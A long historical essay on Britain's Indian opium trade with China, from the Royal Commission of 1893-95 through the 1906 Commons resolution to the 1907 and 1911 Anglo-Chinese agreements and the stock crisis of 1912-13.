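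The two sides disagreed about what the doctors had said. Of the 130 doctors Pease counted, 51 were against opium and 51 were for it. Fowler said that only 20 of 146 were against it. The Commission's own table lists 81 government doctors, 65 private ones and 15 medical missionaries, so Fowler's total matches the government and private doctors without the missionaries. Pease's count included only 34 private doctors and probably missed about half of them.

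Pease's figures are still useful for comparing groups. He counted 20 of 82 government doctors (about a quarter) as against opium, compared with 17 of 34 private doctors and all 14 missionary doctors. A doctor's opinion evidently varied with his employer. Government doctors may have been protecting their careers, but they also saw different patients, and missionary doctors belonged to churches that had already condemned the drug.

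### The question, the witnesses and sincere belief

Opium revenue could have influenced the inquiry through the question the commission was given, the choice of witnesses, or the beliefs officials had sincerely formed while running the system. The record supports all three to some degree, but the choice of question had the largest effect.

George Russell, the junior minister at the India Office, had prepared Gladstone's motion, so the department that supervised the opium revenue wrote the terms of the inquiry into it. Those terms excluded any search for savings, and they excluded China, where the case against the trade was strongest. Mowbray, who defended the report, told the Commons that the evidence the Commission heard in England, mostly about China, was much stronger than anything it heard in India. Even an honest commission with these instructions would probably have reached much the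 same conclusions. Gladstone may not have intended this, since he said he wanted to keep an open mind and had opposed the first war with China in 1840, but Lyall understood that such an inquiry could have this effect.

Officials interfered with witnesses, and Ellis's examples are too specific to dismiss. But the Anti-Opium Society put forward 152 people, and the Commission heard them all. The interference probably made the majority for the government look larger than it was. It is less likely to have created that majority, because most of the Indian press independently said the same things.

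Sincere belief explains most of the official testimony. Lyall's private letters and diary show a man working hard for a cause he thought right, and Roberts and Mowbray, who had never served in India, came to agree with him. Still, belief and interest are hard to separate in people who had spent their careers inside the system. Richards concedes that a serving official who spoke against opium might have displeased his superiors. The best-known official critics, such as Charles Aitchison, worked in Burma, which had no opium export trade to lose.

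The money had its most direct effect on the Commission's conclusions. Brassey, looking for a compromise, suggested to Lansdowne that the government end the Bengal monopoly and let licensed private makers produce the opium, as in Malwa. This would have taken the state out of the business without banning the drug, but it would have cut the revenue sharply. Lansdowne and Lyall argued against it. Lyall had written to Lansdowne in October 1893 about the danger to the revenue, and he complained that Brassey thought too much about the strength of the anti-opium party among British voters.

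Lyall also pressed Brassey to settle the conclusions before the members left India, apparently because he feared the political pressure they would face in London. On 19 February 1894, in Bombay, Brassey presented draft resolutions that Lyall would not accept. "We were both a little hot over it", Lyall wrote in his diary. He spent the next few days lobbying Mowbray and Arthur Pease. On the 22nd, while Wilson was away ill, Lyall proposed his own changes to the first two resolutions, and after a long argument everyone present agreed. The amended resolutions rejected prohibition and opposed ending the exports to China. Arthur Pease accepted them with a reservation about the Bengal export trade, which dismayed his fellow campaigners.

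Richards tells this story himself, and it fits poorly with his view that manipulation played no part in the agreement between the Commission and the government. The members may have reported the evidence on opium eating fairly. But the chairman had been considering a middle course, and he dropped it under pressure from people who objected mainly to the loss of money.

### Ten years of quiet

The Commons rejected Pease's motion by 176 to 59 in May 1895. Wilson, left with two minutes at the end of the debate, had asked whether the government would at least act on the advice about smoking. *The Lancet*, a medical journal that had once supported the campaigners, called the report a "crushing blow" to the "anti-opium faddists".

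Richards says the Commission took opium off the British public agenda for another fifteen years. In Parliament the lull lasted about eleven years. The change of government also contributed, because the Liberals lost office a month after the debate and the Conservatives, among whom the campaign had fewer allies, governed for the next ten years. Ellis had reminded the House that more than one royal commission had gone against the opponents of the Contagious Diseases Acts, which allowed the police to force medical examinations on prostitutes, yet Parliament had repealed the Acts in 1886. The Commons returned to opium in 1906, under a Liberal Secretary of State for India, John Morley, who had voted with Pease in 1891 and had a low opinion of the Commission's report.

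## Why Britain agreed to stop in 1906 and 1907

On 30 May 1906 the House of Commons resolved that the opium trade between India and China was "morally indefensible" and asked ministers to bring it to a "speedy close". According to Hansard (1906), no member called for a count of votes. Within two years, Britain and China had agreed to end the trade.

Four things had changed since the Royal Commission reported in 1895. Opium had become less important to India's budget, the Liberals had returned to power in Britain, China had begun to suppress the drug at home, and the United States had taken up the cause.

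| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 1906 | The Liberals win a landslide election in Britain |
| 30 May 1906 | The Commons passes its resolution |
| Summer 1906 | The Government of India announces that it will sell 52,800 chests of Bengal opium in 1907 |
| 20 September 1906 | An imperial edict orders the Chinese to give up opium within ten years |
| 17 October 1906 | The United States proposes an international inquiry |
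| End of 1906 | China puts its proposals to Britain |
| 21 February 1907 | The Government of India sends London its views on them |
| 3 February 1908 | The Secretary of State tells the Commons that China has accepted Britain's terms |

### A smaller revenue

John Morley, the new Secretary of State for India, told the Commons that opium had supplied 14% of India's main revenues in 1880 and now supplied 7%. He said it brought in £2,295,000 "this year", which was probably a budget forecast, since the financial year was only two months old. The accounts later showed a net revenue of about £3.75 million, so Morley had greatly understated the revenue India would give up.

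Morley then quoted Edward Baker, the finance member of the Viceroy's council. In his budget speech that March, Baker had welcomed opium's shrinking share of the revenue with "lively satisfaction", because the income was so unpredictable. According to Gibbon's thesis *Opium, the British Empire and the Beginnings of an International Drugs Control* (2014), which draws on the Government of India's secret files, Baker had apparently also hinted to a Chinese diplomat, Tang Shaoyi, that India was willing to give up its opium exports to China. He may have done so in 1905, when Tang was in Calcutta for talks about Tibet (Hansard, 1905). India's position had changed considerably since the Royal Commission's inquiry, when the Viceroy had resisted even a compromise that would have cut the revenue.

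The smaller revenue does not explain why Britain acted in 1906. Opium's share had been just as low in 1902-03, when India had a large surplus, which the government used to cut the salt duty. After the Commons resolution, officials in Calcutta still planned to continue the trade, and that summer they announced sales of 4,400 chests a month for the whole of 1907. Competition from Chinese growers gave them reason to expect less from opium in future, but also to sell as much as they could while the market lasted.

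### The new House of Commons

Many of the members elected in 1906 had promised voters that they would oppose the opium trade. Morley wrote to the Viceroy, Lord Minto, that the resolution would have passed by 200 votes if the House had held a formal vote. The resolution was worded as though the House had condemned the trade before ("reaffirms its conviction"), but this was the first time it had done so. The Commons had never finished voting in 1891 and had rejected Pease's motion in 1895.

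Theodore Taylor, the Lancashire member who proposed the resolution, repeated much of Pease's case and added newer evidence. Australia and New Zealand had passed strict laws against opium smoking, and the Transvaal had restricted the drug to medical use. Mine owners there would not let their Chinese workers smoke it. Taylor also argued that India could now spend less on its army, because Russia, which British officials feared would invade India, had just lost a war with Japan. If the savings fell short, he wanted Britain to help India for two or three years.

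Morley was less encouraging about the money. He told members to find the savings before giving up opium, and noted that nobody cheered. He doubted that the Chancellor of the Exchequer would spend long discussing a request for £3 million. He warned that Britain had treaties with the princes whose subjects grew Malwa opium and could not simply order them to stop. But he promised that if China proposed in good faith to restrict opium consumption, Britain would agree, "even though it might cost us some sacrifice".

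In 1891 ministers had told the House that they would send no instructions to India. Morley's promise was conditional, but he wanted to keep it and had the power to do so. In March 1906 Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, had written to him, "if you will take Opium (this sounds bad) I shall be delighted". The cabinet gave Morley "carte blanche". His junior minister was John Ellis, who had attacked the Royal Commission's handling of evidence in 1895. Just before the debate Sir Thomas Holderness, the revenue secretary at the India Office, held long interviews with Morley to try to soften his low opinion of the Commission's report.

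The pressure on Morley came from Britain. Gibbon finds little political demand in India for ending the trade, and most nationalist leaders accepted its end without pressing for it. However, Sir Henry Cotton, an MP who had retired from government service in India, claimed that educated Indians strongly opposed the trade.

Morley was more cautious than his campaigning friends. When Henry Wilson and others urged him to move faster in August 1907, he replied that a man could get from the top of a house to the bottom by the window or the stairs, and that he preferred the stairs. The government had made no visible progress in the first months after the resolution. In July 1906, according to Hansard (1906), the Prime Minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, said he did not expect to need legislation. A member asked whether he intended to carry out the vote, and he replied, "That is exactly what I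 said." When the member asked what he meant, the Speaker said the question had been answered.

### China's edict

China had its own reasons to act. After the Boxer uprising of 1900, a violent movement against foreigners and missionaries, foreign armies occupied Peking, and the foreign powers made China agree to pay an indemnity of about £65 million. The court of the Empress Dowager Cixi then began reforms, hoping to keep the country together and stop further foreign encroachment. The edict of September 1906 was one of these reforms. The officials who wrote its enforcement regulations also asked the court to seek an agreement with Britain to reduce opium imports each year in step with the Chinese crop.

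The British vote may have encouraged Chinese officials, who had translations of the resolution and Morley's speech, made from copies that George Morrison, the Peking correspondent of *The Times*, had given to Tang. But Morrison reported that the challenge embarrassed them, because China earned £850,000 a year from duties on imported opium. On 8 September, twelve days before the edict, he wrote that they had no present wish to restrict their opium revenue.

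Gibbon thinks that the resolution and unofficial hints from India encouraged China to ask Britain for an agreement. That is plausible, but it does not explain why China set out to suppress its own opium crop, which was a much greater sacrifice. According to a Government of India estimate, Chinese authorities collected £5.4 million a year from native opium and at most £700,000 from Indian opium. In *Reform, Nationalism and Internationalism* (1991), the historian T. D. Reins calls the campaign against opium perhaps the most surprising of the late Qing reforms and says that the Chinese had markedly reduced both growing and smoking before the end of 1908.

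After the edict, Britain moved from a general promise to negotiation. Sir Ernest Satow, until recently the British minister in Peking, had already told Morley that influential people in China wanted to get rid of opium. On 6 August Morley warned Minto that no British government could resist such feeling, even if Parliament had to fill the gap in India's budget. After the edict he told Minto, "you will have to think of something". In October he overruled a hesitant committee of his advisory council, pointing out that the edict had stirred up British feeling again.

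Yet five months after Parliament had asked for a speedy close to the trade, Morley, who had the power to begin ending it, still had no plan of his own. On 29 October he told the Commons that he had received nothing from the Chinese government but would consider specific proposals when they came (Hansard, 1906).

### American and diplomatic pressure

After the United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, it sent a commission to study how other governments in Asia dealt with opium. The commission reported in 1905, and Congress banned opium in the islands from 1908, except for medicine. Morley quoted the commission's view that no financial gain could compensate for the evil. The American example helped the British campaigners, who had long relied on missionaries and could now point to a government that had acted.

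The commission's report was less one-sided than campaigners suggested. Morley told the House that the commission considered a government monopoly one of the best ways to restrict opium and praised British efforts in Burma. It had also found no evidence that China was very anxious to give up the drug.

The American proposal for an international inquiry came a month after the Chinese edict, so it cannot have caused the edict or the British resolution. The proposal did make it harder for Britain to back out. Holderness drafted a reply full of objections, and Morley had them removed. Morley wrote to Minto that refusing would put Britain in the wrong with "the civilized world", and especially with opinion in England and Scotland. He also thought an inquiry would make it harder for China to favour its own opium and revenue.

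The Foreign Office wanted to hold the Qing empire together, and it hoped for Chinese goodwill and more trade while other powers competed for influence. Gibbon gives these aims a large part in the decision, but Grey's readiness to hand opium over to Morley suggests that they did not drive it. They gave the Foreign Office a reason to support an agreement that the India Office was already seeking.

### The doubts in Calcutta

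Baker and his colleagues discussed the Chinese proposals in secret minutes between December 1906 and February 1907. Most of them did not trust China. It had asked to raise the combined duty and likin on Indian opium from 110 to 220 taels per picul. William Meyer, the financial secretary, called this an "ingenious" plan to move India's opium revenue "from our coffers to theirs".

His reasoning was sound for Bengal opium. The Government of India decided how many chests to sell, so a higher Chinese tax would not reduce the number. Merchants would bid less at the Calcutta auctions, and the Chinese government would collect the difference. His reasoning was weaker for Malwa opium, because private traders might send fewer chests if the tax rose and the pass fee did not fall.

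China's earlier attempts to get more money from opium added to the suspicion. Bepin Babu, who wrote a history of the dispute for the Viceroy's council, listed those made since 1900. In 1901 China had proposed a state monopoly to help pay the Boxer indemnity. In 1904 officials at Canton had put an extra charge on prepared opium and refused to withdraw it when Britain protested. Bepin Babu sympathized with a government so deep in debt, but wondered whether it was now using the Commons resolution to carry out its old plan. Henry Howard, an under-secretary in the finance department, said more bluntly that the proposals were "not bona fide".

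Meyer doubted that China could enforce a ban even if it was sincere. China proposed to cure some 8 million adults of the opium habit in ten years, although the central government had lost much of its control over the provinces. He estimated that only £1.75 million of China's £6.75 million opium revenue reached the central government. The provinces kept most of the rest, so he thought they were unlikely to help abolish it. Holderness, in London, thought the same division of revenue allowed the ministers in Peking to contemplate a ban calmly, because provincial governments would bear most of the cost.

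The officials' own experience in Burma made them still more pessimistic. Since 1893 the government there had tried to confine opium among Burmans to registered users who already had the habit. Baker admitted that after thirteen years and lavish spending it had made "scarcely any appreciable progress", although it was at least as strong as China's government and Burma grew no opium of its own. Harvey Adamson, the council's Home member, who had spent much of his career in Burma, wrote that the habit was as common as ever despite higher prices, limits on each sale, severe punishments for smugglers and large rewards for informers. He added that people who could not get opium had begun to buy smuggled morphia and cocaine, which he considered much worse.

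Burma was a serious warning about smuggling and substitutes, but an imperfect guide to China. The British had banned opium for Burmans while selling it legally to their Chinese neighbours, so a legal supply remained nearby, and it was foreign rulers who imposed the ban. Sir John Jordan, Satow's successor in Peking, had earlier doubted China's campaign, but in a dispatch of November 1906 he reported that it had wide public support. Meyer accepted much of Jordan's report, but expected the enthusiasm to fade.

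Baker advised his colleagues, when writing to London, to stress the difficulty of the task rather than question China's sincerity. They knew that Morley disliked such doubts. On 17 February 1907, before their dispatch reached him, he wrote to Minto that he was tired of "cynical incredulity" about China. He argued that reforms often began with an honest minority surrounded by people with worse motives, in Europe too.

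Even so, Calcutta did not refuse. Meyer thought the government could not object to ending the exports, as long as they ended gradually and China did not tax Indian opium unfairly. J. F. Finlay, the secretary of the finance department, wanted proof that Chinese production was falling. He thought China would most probably just take over the revenue while its people smoked as much as before, and that India would have to face this eventually but should put it off as long as possible. The dispatch of 21 February warned that ending the trade hastily would cause great suffering among growers and in the princely states, but said India had "no idea" of using this to justify a refusal.

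### How London kept Calcutta out

The Government of India had weakened its own position in 1901 by persuading London to end India's annual payment of £12,000 towards Britain's diplomatic posts in China. It had argued that the opium trade gave India no special interest in diplomacy at Peking or in the treaty ports, where foreigners had the right to trade. Jordan now conducted the opium negotiations and reported to the Foreign Office, so officials in Calcutta depended on London for news. On 25 October 1906, more than a month after the edict, Holderness suggested that they "should perhaps be made aware" of what was happening.

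In December the India Office drafted a letter to the Foreign Office suggesting that India send an opium expert to assist Jordan, but Morley had the suggestion removed. He wrote that it was "premature", though London could consider it if Calcutta asked. In February Meyer urged his colleagues to send their dispatch quickly because he feared that Morley would concede India's case before reading it.

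Morley was already pressing Calcutta to sell less. Holderness had warned that Parliament might think the planned sale of 52,800 chests inconsistent with helping China. After a telegram from London, Calcutta agreed "in deference to your views" to cut the monthly sale from 4,400 chests to 4,000, starting in July. This reduced the year's total by 2,400 chests, less than 5%. London also told the Viceroy to budget for a higher Chinese duty, which his officials were objecting to.

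The dispatch of 21 February still had some effect. Holderness called its account of the harm to growers and the princely states "a powerful statement", and Gibbon thinks it may have helped to secure a gradual reduction. But Morley had favoured a gradual reduction from the start, so it is hard to say how much difference the dispatch made.

### Whose interests the agreement served

Richard Newman's *India and the Anglo-Chinese Opium Agreements, 1907–14* is the other detailed study of the negotiations. In Gibbon's summary, Newman argues that by 1906 moral and political objections carried more weight in Britain than the revenue, but that the terms suited India well. India would reduce its exports rather than let Chinese officials limit imports, so it could plan ahead, cut its contracts with growers first, and keep Chinese customs officers out of its opium administration.

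Gibbon agrees that the method suited India but gives a different reason for it. Limiting imports at the Chinese ports would have required the consent of every power with treaty rights in China. Germany and France were already holding up a ban on morphia imports, and the India Office feared that they would demand concessions in return for their consent. Britain could restrict exports from India without asking anyone, so in May 1907 the India Office proposed this instead.

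Officials in Calcutta had wanted the other powers to join, because Persian and Turkish opium might otherwise replace Indian opium. Morley had some sympathy with them, and wrote in an undated note that it was hard to defend giving up India's revenue without reducing opium smoking in China. But China promised to try to restrict the other imports too, and in February 1908 he put an agreement ahead of Calcutta's wishes and decided to go ahead without waiting for details.

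The two accounts also differ over how far Calcutta believed in the Chinese reforms. Newman thinks the Government of India accepted that they were sincere. The secret minutes are evidence against this, at least for the winter of 1906-07, since even the officials who accepted an agreement suspected a scheme to take India's revenue. Newman's argument about the terms is stronger, because they did give India a gradual and orderly exit. But although the terms suited India, Gibbon's evidence shows that London decided to end the trade and that Calcutta could only try to influence how.

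### Which conditions were necessary

Earlier episodes suggest that no single change would have been enough to end the trade. In 1869 China offered to ban poppy growing if Britain did the same, but no ban followed. In 1892, a year after Pease's success in the Commons, J. G. Alexander of the Anti-Opium Society proposed to Li Hongzhang, a senior Chinese statesman, that Britain and China suppress opium together. Li declined because he was more concerned with the revenue. Between 1902 and 1905 India had a large surplus and opium's share of revenue was already small, but neither government proposed to end the trade.

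By late 1906 Parliament and the Chinese government were both willing to end the trade, and India could afford to lose the revenue. These comparisons cannot show that all three conditions were essential, because more than one was missing each time. In 1869, for example, India was earning far more from opium, and the British government was unwilling to stop.

If opium had still provided 16% of revenue in 1906, the Commons would probably have condemned the trade anyway, since members were not offering to pay, but Morley would have found it much harder to act on their vote. With costs in the same proportion, the net revenue would have been about £8 million, five times that year's surplus, rather than £3.75 million. Morley was unwilling to ask the Chancellor for even £3 million. Calcutta would also have had a much stronger reason to resist. Britain might still have reached an agreement, but probably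 a slower one, or one that required British money.

Cabinet or India Office papers could help settle this if they showed how large a loss ministers were prepared to accept. Britain's other Asian colonies offer a further test, because some depended on opium far more than India did. In May 1908, according to Hansard (1908), a member was still asking the government to end the licensing of opium dens in Hong Kong, the Straits Settlements and Ceylon. If ministers under the same Parliament made more allowance for revenue in those colonies than in India, that would be good evidence that the size of the loss mattered.

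If China had not acted, Morley would probably have reduced the poppy area a little and gone on answering questions in the Commons. He had made his promise depend on a Chinese plan, and he did not press for even a small cut in sales until he had one. MPs might eventually have forced him to do more, but he could have replied, as ministers had in 1891, that Chinese growers would replace the Indian supply.

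It is less certain that China would have acted without the British vote. The best place to look for an answer is the memorials that Chinese officials sent to the throne in the summer of 1906. If the reformers used the vote to persuade the court that Britain would now cooperate, then the vote helped bring about the Chinese request that Morley was waiting for.

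## How the agreements of 1907 and 1911 worked

China made three main proposals in late 1906. India would cut its opium shipments to China each year by a tenth of the starting amount, ending them after ten years. China would post an official at Calcutta to watch the trade. The combined duty and likin on Indian opium would double to 220 taels a chest.

Britain accepted the ten-year period but changed many of the other terms. According to Hansard (1907), ministers told the Commons in July that the Chinese official could come to Calcutta as long as he had no power to interfere. Instead of doubling the duty, they would let it rise to match the tax China actually collected on its own opium, allowing for differences in value and quality. This offer was of little use to China until it raised its lower taxes on native opium. The duty stayed at 110 taels until 1911.

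Britain also made its cuts depend on China's, so that Indian exports would fall only *pari passu*, or in equal step, with Chinese production. Britain committed itself to a three-year trial, from January 1908 to the end of 1910. If China had done its part by then, India would continue cutting until exports ended in 1917. If China failed, as some officials in Calcutta expected, India could reconsider after lowering yearly exports by only 15,300 chests.

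### Counting imports or exports

Both governments spoke of a tenth, but they disagreed about the total from which to calculate it. China counted its imports, which it put at 42,320 chests, while India preferred to count its exports. Dixon (1922), in *The Truth About Indian Opium*, a pamphlet for the India Office, puts these exports at 67,000 chests a year to all countries between 1901 and 1905, of which China took 51,000. Some of the difference between the two figures for China was probably opium that Chinese customs officers never recorded because it was smuggled in or went no further than Hong Kong.

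The agreement used Britain's figure of 51,000 chests, and the choice mattered most at the start. With an annual cut of 5,100 chests, India could still send China 45,900 in 1908. The Chinese thought they had been importing only 42,320 a year, so by their count the ceiling required no reduction until 1909. Starting from the Chinese figure would have allowed about 190,400 chests over the ten years instead of 229,500, a difference of nearly a full year's imports.

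Counting exports from India was more reliable than counting imports at the Chinese ports, and it spared Britain from negotiating with the other treaty powers. Officials in India knew how many chests they sold at Calcutta and passed through Bombay. A count at the Chinese ports would have missed smuggled opium, and the Chinese government, which would have done the counting, had an interest in the result.

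The Government of India did not control where merchants took a chest of opium once they had bought it. The 1907 terms limited India's total opium exports and assumed that 16,000 chests a year would keep going to countries other than China.

| Year | Ceiling on all Indian exports (chests) | Part meant for China (chests) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 67,000 | 51,000 |
| 1908 | 61,900 | 45,900 |
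| 1909 | 56,800 | 40,800 |
| 1910 | 51,700 | 35,700 |
| 1911 | 46,600 | 30,600 |
| 1912 | 41,500 | 25,500 |
| 1913 | 36,400 | 20,400 |
| 1914 | 31,300 | 15,300 |
| 1915 | 26,200 | 10,200 |
| 1916 | 21,100 | 5,100 |
| 1917 | 16,000 | 0 |

In 1909 opium prices in China reached record levels, and merchants sent China some of the chests meant for other markets. Chinese customs recorded imports of 42,136 chests that year, up from 41,851 in 1908, even though India had lowered its ceiling by another 5,100 chests.

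Edwin Montagu, the junior minister for India, told Parliament that under the 1907 terms India did not have to separate the opium meant for China from the rest, and China had no power to keep any of it out (Hansard, 1911). India did not begin certifying the chests meant for China until 1911.

### Where India made its cuts

The Government of India made most of the cuts in Bengal, where it controlled the whole business. Poppy had covered an average of 615,000 acres there in the five years before 1906-07, and the government limited the next year's crop to 562,000. According to Dixon, the government's factories made 48,750 chests for export in 1905-06 but only 15,000 in 1910-11. Malwa growers had already been planting less because of bad seasons and Chinese competition, so the government could leave them a larger share of the shrinking trade.

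The government still had to limit how much Malwa opium left Bombay, so it rationed export permits. Leslie Scott, a Conservative member of Parliament, described the system in Hansard (1913). Besides paying the pass fee, which had risen to 1,200 rupees a chest, an exporter had to buy a permit at auction, at an average price of 2,300 rupees. The auctions spared officials from deciding which traders should lose their business. Merchants, however, paid the government a high price for the right to export long before they knew whether they could sell the opium in China.

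### Checking China's side

China's task was much larger and harder to measure. Jordan, the British minister, estimated in 1907 that China grew six-sevenths of the opium it consumed. If India's 51,000 chests were the other seventh, China grew about 306,000, and a yearly cut of a tenth meant about 31,000 fewer chests each year, six times India's reduction.

Nobody knew how large the Chinese crop was. In 1882 a British vice-consul named Spence estimated that Szechuan, Yunnan and some neighbouring districts in the south-west alone produced 224,000 piculs. With such uncertain figures, no inspector could have shown that Chinese production had fallen by exactly a tenth in a year.

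Britain relied instead on its consuls, its legation in Peking and the missionaries who wrote to them. According to Dixon's summary of their reports, a legation official found in June 1908 that the central government was still energetic but provincial officials were growing apathetic. Many provinces nevertheless had less poppy than before. In 1909 an international opium commission met in Shanghai. According to Gibbon, Britain saw the meeting as a chance to hold China to its side of the agreement. The delegates formally recognized China's sincerity and progress, though some had expressed serious doubts during the proceedings.

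The legation regarded Szechuan, the largest opium province, as the great test. Officials there had forbidden farmers to sow poppy in the autumn of 1909. Sir Alexander Hosie, a British official who had reported on the campaign since 1908, made a long tour of the poppy provinces and gave his findings in March 1911:

| Province | What Hosie reported |
|---|---|
| Shansi | No poppy growing |
| Szechuan | Poppy suppressed "for the present" |
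| Yunnan | Production down by 75% |
| Kansu | More poppy in some districts, much less in others |
| Shensi | Very little decrease |

Hosie also found that raw opium in Yunnan cost six times as much as in 1907. This is useful evidence that cultivation had fallen, because farmers could conceal their fields from a traveller more easily than the market price. Hoarding may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

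These findings were too uneven to prove that China as a whole had cut its crop by the required 30%. Some provinces had done much more, while Shensi had hardly started. The Government of India nevertheless accepted that the crop had fallen substantially and did not insist on statistics. British campaigners put the fall at 70 to 80% by the middle of 1910. They had no reliable count either, but even half that fall would have met the 30% requirement.

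### The agreement of 1911

By late 1910 China wanted to end the trade sooner. Theodore Taylor, who had proposed the Commons resolution of 1906, said that when China's first National Assembly met that October, it began by pressing the government for stronger measures against opium. In *India and the Anglo-Chinese Opium Agreements, 1907–14*, Newman argues that China had the upper hand in the negotiations that followed, at least from November, whereas Reins, the historian of the late Qing reforms, gives the impression that Britain dominated them.

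The terms Jordan signed in Peking on 8 May 1911 mostly support Newman. The full text is in the Treaty Series' *Agreement between the United Kingdom and China Relating to Opium* (1911). Britain agreed to continue the cuts for the remaining seven years and to raise the duty from 110 to 350 taels a chest, far more than the 220 China had requested. In return, China would tax its own opium at 230 taels for the same weight. The two governments treated these rates as equivalent, presumably because Indian opium was worth more.

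China could also end all imports of Indian opium before 1917 by giving clear proof that nobody in the country was growing opium. A single province could shut out Indian opium once it had suppressed its own crop and stopped opium coming in from other parts of China, which gave provincial officials a reason to enforce the ban on poppy. Canton and Shanghai, the main ports of entry, would be the last to close.

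For the first time, China could check how much Indian opium was legally meant for its market. India would issue a numbered permit for each chest, up to 30,600 in 1911 and 5,100 fewer each year after that. A Chinese official in India would receive a copy of the permit before the chest left India. He could now watch the packing as well as the sales, and ask to be present when an Indian official sealed the chest.

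Britain had much greater powers of inspection. Its officials could travel through China to look for poppy, accompanied by a Chinese official if the Chinese government wished. Both governments had to accept the British officials' judgment of how much poppy was growing. China's official in India still had no power to interfere.

Britain's main gain was Article 7, which required China to remove the restrictions that Canton and other provincial authorities had placed on the wholesale trade. Certified chests could enter any open treaty port, and merchants would pay no wholesale tax beyond the import duty. If China broke these promises, Britain could suspend or end the agreement at any time. But the same article let the Chinese government continue to suppress opium smoking and regulate retail sales, so it could still make it illegal for most of the wholesalers' customers to buy.

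The negotiators also had to deal with opium shipped before India introduced permits. Montagu estimated that there were 21,000 such chests at Hong Kong and the treaty ports. China agreed to admit them at the old duty, and India agreed to cut its exports by the same number over the next three years, about 7,000 a year. This lowered the ceilings to about 18,500 chests in 1912, 13,400 in 1913 and 8,300 in 1914.

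The subtraction came too late to reduce imports in 1911. Taylor asked whether the old stocks and the new permits together would bring more Indian opium into China that year than before the cuts began. Montagu admitted that the total might slightly exceed the earlier average of 51,000 chests. He objected that imports in an exceptional year should not be confused with exports, although the imports were what reached smokers.

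### Poppy returns during the revolution

In October 1911 a revolution broke out against the Qing dynasty, and within months China was a republic. Farmers took advantage of the disorder to plant poppy again. Reports of cultivation came from Yunnan in November and from near Chengtu, the capital of Szechuan, in January. In May 1912 Grey, still Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that poppy was growing in provinces that the Chinese government could not effectively control, according to Hansard (1912).

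The campaign's earlier success made poppies more tempting to grow. Chinese production had fallen faster than Indian exports, so anyone who still grew opium could sell it for far more than before. One member of Parliament, Towyn Jones, said that opium prices had risen fourfold as China cut its crop. Farmers also asked why their government should punish them for growing a drug that foreigners could import legally.

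If Britain had applied the *pari passu* condition strictly, India could have stopped cutting its exports. Ministers instead said they would carry out their side of the agreement whatever happened in China, hoping that a settled government would resume the work. Francis Acland, the junior minister at the Foreign Office, explained in Hansard (1912) that the revolutionaries had chosen some governors for the money they could raise, and that the new republic needed time to replace them. He thought it would be utterly unfair to abandon the agreement over a crop planted amid chaos.

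Ministers still tried to pressure China. In June, according to the Evening Post's *Opium Culture in China* (1912), Montagu said that China's inability to enforce the agreement in the provinces must delay British recognition of its new government.

### Provinces shut out legal opium

Towards the end of 1912 the republican government gained more control over the provinces and began punishing growers more harshly than the Qing had. Taylor told the Commons in December that Hunan's government had recently beheaded five people for producing opium. Some provinces also kept out Indian opium that China had agreed to admit. A press report sent from Peking that December, reproduced by the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, repeated a complaint from Bombay merchants that Chekiang, Kiangsi and Hunan had practically excluded Indian opium while special shops sold Chinese opium.

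Acland agreed that provincial governments had broken Article 7 by restricting the wholesale trade. He was less certain about the central government's retail rules. If only registered smokers could buy opium, as the government intended, wholesalers would soon run out of customers even though nobody had stopped their trade directly. Acland argued that to "regulate" a trade surely meant allowing it to continue. That is a natural reading, but the article also protected laws to suppress smoking, and no government could suppress smoking while leaving the retail trade intact.

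In a more alarming dispute, the governor of Anhwei province burned seven cases of opium at Anking, the provincial capital, and Fraser, the British consul in Shanghai, went to investigate in a gunboat. Edmund Harvey, a Quaker member of Parliament, asked the Commons how England would feel if a French gunboat came up the Thames to Oxford over a local measure against absinthe. Harvey said the opium had a Chinese owner, but according to Newman's sources it belonged to E. D. Sassoon, a foreign trading firm. Newman rejects the view of some historians that Britain was threatening another opium war. Grey had ordered Fraser to do no more than make enquiries.

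Depending on which parts were quoted, the same few letters from missionaries could make China's campaign against opium look like a success or a fraud. In May 1913 Sir J. D. Rees, a former Indian official, read the Commons a report from the town of Ninghai that farmers had planted five times as much opium as in earlier years and that the head of the local anti-opium bureau smoked it himself. Taylor then read out the part that Rees's source, *The Times*, had omitted. A new magistrate had closed the opium dens, the head of the bureau had fled, and officials were searching the countryside for growers.

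Customs records fit Taylor's account better. They show 19,875 piculs of Chinese opium arriving at the treaty ports in 1910, 3,384 in 1911 and 790 in 1912. But they could not show how much travelled by back roads, and Acland himself said the revolution had led to a large increase in poppy growing.

Article 3, which let provinces close to Indian opium one by one, offered a better way to settle such disputes. In 1913, according to the British colonial file *CO129-406* (1913), the governor of Chekiang asked for British delegates to tour his province in late spring or early summer, when poppy flowers would be easy to see, and check whether anyone was still growing the crop. Chekiang had been wrong to exclude Indian opium before proving that it had suppressed its own, but the prospect of excluding it legally gave the governor a reason to invite foreign inspectors.

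### Opium that nobody could sell

Merchants kept buying certified opium in India while they could sell less and less of it in China. Scott said that 27,500 chests, worth about £8 million, were in the Chinese ports by January 1913. Dixon gives 30,000 at Shanghai alone. Scott's figure was almost twice the 15,300 chests that India still planned to send from 1915 to 1917.

Estimates of the opium's value ranged from less than £4 million to £12 million, depending partly on who made them and whether the opium was likely to sell. According to Towyn Jones, banks had lent £4 million to £5 million against the stocks. If the lower valuations were right, some of those loans exceeded the value of the opium that secured them.

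In June 1912 eleven banks and the senior foreign consul in Shanghai protested to the foreign ministers in Peking. Newman found that the complaints came mainly from smaller banks and importers. Fraser thought the Sassoon companies and the Hong Kong and Shanghai Bank were large enough to survive the crisis.

The merchants asked the Government of India to enforce the agreement, take back the opium and refund them, or suspend its sales until they had cleared their stocks. They argued that they had bought the opium because Britain had promised them access to China. Acland replied that Britain had never promised them a profitable market. The agreement allowed China to close provinces, and if the Chinese stopped smoking, nobody would buy the opium anyway.

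Acland was right about these risks, and the merchants said they had accepted the risk that provinces would close. But they had not accepted illegal obstruction by officials whom Britain would not force to comply. Rees fairly said that it would be a bad day when trusting the good faith of the British government counted as "a speculation". Scott thought the Government of India should negotiate with China to take the stocks off the market, since it had already received the merchants' money. His proposal would have placed more of the burden on the seller, which had profited from the trade.

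Others suggested ways to spare the merchants without making the Chinese smoke the opium. Harvey said that Britain could use part of the Boxer indemnity for compensation, or that the merchants could sell the stocks to smokers in Siam and the Dutch East Indies. Taylor wanted India to suspend its opium sales, and the government chose this course.

### The end of sales for China

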